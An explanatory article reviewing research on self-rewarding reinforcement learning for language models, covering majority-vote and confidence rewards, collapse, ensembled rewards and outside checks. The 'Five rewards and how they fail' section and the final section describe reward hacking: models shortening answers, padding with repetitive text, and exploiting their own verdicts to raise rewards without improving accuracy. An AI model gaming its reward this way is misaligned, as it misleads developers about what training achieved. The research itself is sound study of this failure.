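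### Rewarding mistakes does the most harm

To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on newly generated arithmetic problems, adding chosen kinds of error to correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and training collapsed once the noise passed a certain level. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because it teaches the model to produce wrong answers rather than just weakening the push towards right ones. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

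In a further experiment, they trained on majority rewards but used the answer key to correct some of the errors.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

In the second experiment, correcting all the under-rewards helped about as much as correcting 30% of the over-rewards. This shows that over-rewards account for most of the accuracy lost to majority rewards, but not that each one does more harm than an under-reward, because there were more over-rewards to correct. In the ten attempts above, for instance, 30% of the seven over-rewards is about two, the same as the number of under-rewards. The evidence that each over-reward does more harm comes from the first experiment, which held the amount of noise fixed.

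### Five rewards and how they fail

Self-reward often works at first. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems. Early on, majority rewards did at least as well as rewards from an answer key. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers tuned the settings for five rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

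| Reward | How it is computed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the token probabilities | Answers became ever shorter |
| Average log-probability | Mean log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token entropy | Minus the average spread of the next-token probabilities | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token probabilities from an even spread | Slow decline |
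| Majority vote | 1 for the most common answer, 0 otherwise | Slow decline |

The first failure arises because the reward is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks as the output gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning that would have led it to the right answer.

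Averaging removes that penalty but creates another loophole. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. The model then adds 150 tokens of repeated text, which are so predictable that they average −0.01. The new average is

(50 × (−0.5) + 150 × (−0.01))/200 = −0.13.

The reward has risen a great deal, but the answer is no better. Token entropy has the same weakness, because a model is rarely uncertain about the next word of a phrase it keeps repeating. As with the illusory truth effect, repetition makes text easier to process without adding evidence, but here the model learns to produce the repetition itself.

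A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so neither brevity nor padding can raise it directly. It can still rise if the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Self-certainty also declined slowly, but this is harder to explain from its formula, since it too is a per-token average that confident repetition could plausibly raise. He and colleagues suggest only that it sharpens the model's probabilities less aggressively.

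They also prove that majority rewards eventually move all the probability to the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is right, provided that this answer stays the most common and every update makes some progress. In a check on four problems, the leading answer's share grew from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. When the researchers trained the model on 25 single problems, rewarding average log-probability, its top answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the rest, training mostly increased its confidence in its original top answer.

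### Why the early gains can be real

A model that is usually right benefits from becoming surer of its first choice, but self-reward can also help when the majority answer is often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of errors in training rewards, describes an experiment in which 37% of majority answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so few attempts match a wrong majority. If two of ten attempts share one wrong answer and the other eight make eight different mistakes, the majority reward correctly marks those eight as wrong. Majority rewards in that line of work raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%.

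This protection disappears as training makes the attempts more alike. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities are also more common on harder questions. By the review's count, the majority in one study was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

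Weak majorities can do disproportionate damage because GRPO gives each rewarded attempt a higher score when fewer attempts are rewarded. If a share *f* of the attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded attempt scores √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 0.65 when seven of ten attempts agree and 2.0 when only two do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes giving no positive reward unless the leading answer is well ahead. This avoids reinforcing guesses but would still reward a confident wrong majority.

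More attempts don't solve the problem either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by bad luck in sampling from those caused by a model's settled preference for a wrong answer. Larger groups of attempts reduce errors from bad luck, but they don't correct a settled preference. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in 75% of groups of 11 attempts and in 98% of groups of 101.

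Small training sets seem safer. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't lead to collapse, while training on 512 or more did. In one test, they chose 32 training problems on which nearly all the model's initial majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on other problems. The rewards can't have taught it the right answers, so it must have learned something else, perhaps how to format an answer. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi mention that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One disputed explanation is that this model had already seen many of the test problems.

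Tan and colleagues' arithmetic problems avoid that difficulty because they are newly generated. Random rewards did not improve the model on these problems, while majority rewards raised its accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4%. At least some of the gains from self-reward must therefore come from information in the reward.

### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, defend this kind of training mathematically. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is its log-probability, so training rewards only ease of generation. They prove that repeated rounds concentrate a model's probability on its most likely answer, and that the effect of its initial uncertainty fades exponentially with the number of rounds. With *n* training examples per round, the share of prompts on which the model remains uncertain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

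Typicality bias in human preference data can cause the same kind of sharpening, but here the preference comes from the model itself and the sharpening repeats every round. If there are two possible answers and each round squares their probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, an answer that starts at 60% reaches 96% after three rounds.

The theorem guarantees that the model becomes sure of whichever answer it rates most likely, whether or not that answer is correct. Fu et al. call this process stabilisation and self-correction. He et al. prove a similar convergence for majority rewards and use it to explain collapse. The two results are compatible, because the same process helps when the most likely answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

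The assumptions also exclude several practical problems:

- All answers have the same length. This rules out the shrinking answers that the probability reward produced in He and colleagues' experiments, although that reward ranks answers exactly as total log-probability does.
- The likeliest answer must keep at least some minimum probability, *c*, on every prompt and in every round. The bound contains 1/√*c*, so it becomes useless when *c* is tiny. A 500-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻²³.
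- The likeliest answer must stay ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin, which excludes near-ties.
- The ideal result of each update must be within the model's reach. Fu and colleagues work out the guarantee for a simple class of models, linear softmax models, and leave full transformers, the design behind current language models, to future work.

The theory therefore explains how self-reward can make a model consistent. Whether consistency improves accuracy depends on how often the model's first choice was right.

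### Pooling answers from several models

Tan and colleagues' correction, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards, makes the reward depend less on any one model's opinion. They train two copies of a model on different questions. For each question, both copies make eight attempts, and the method averages how often each answer appears. It then blends the two kinds of reward:

reward = (1 − *α*) × (pooled share of this answer) + *α* × (1 if this is the pooled majority, otherwise 0),

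where *α* is higher when the copies are more confident in the pooled majority.

Suppose the first copy, like the model in the earlier example, gives one wrong answer in 70% of its attempts and the right answer in 20%. The second copy gives that wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one 70% of the time. The pooled shares are 40% for the wrong answer and 45% for the right one. If *α* is 0.45, the right answer earns 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.70 and the wrong one earns 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. Under the majority reward with the first copy alone, the right answer would have earned 0 and the wrong one 1.

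The method also uses fewer attempts with the majority answer when the copies are unsure of it. When the pooled majority was wrong, this selection lowered the average reward error from 65.5% to 50.5%. Training two copies takes about twice the memory, but the researchers merge them into a single model at the end, which needs no extra resources to run.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. The last column is the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

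| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Frequency | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement across reworded questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Checked answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The ensemble beat the best other self-reward by 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) and fell 1.4 points (3.6%) short of training on checked answers. On the arithmetic problems, its lead over the other self-rewards was larger, but it remained far behind training on checked answers. With four copies, it reached 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best other self-reward and 93.2% for checked answers.

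The last column shows that every self-reward, including the ensemble, left the model solving fewer problems in eight attempts than it did before training. This decline is not visible in average accuracy. The models became more consistent but stopped finding some right answers they had previously found only occasionally.

Pooling can correct a mistake only if the copies don't share it, and both copies start as the same model. The pooled majority was more accurate than the average copy by 0.5 points at the start of training, 4.9 points partway through and 2.1 points at the end. The method also weights each answer by the average probability of its tokens when it sets *α*, so ease of generation still somewhat affects the reward.

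### Adding an outside check

Training on the model's own verdicts gave the worst results in the table, but it can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, which takes a search to find but only a single calculation to check. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as it learned to exploit its own checking, and then recovered. Its true success rate kept rising, and it did much better than when trained on average log-probability. A version that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

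An independent check doesn't have to cover everything. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, supports it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on known answers. Another study obtained correct answers for only 20% of the training problems, which prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately but not when they picked them at random.
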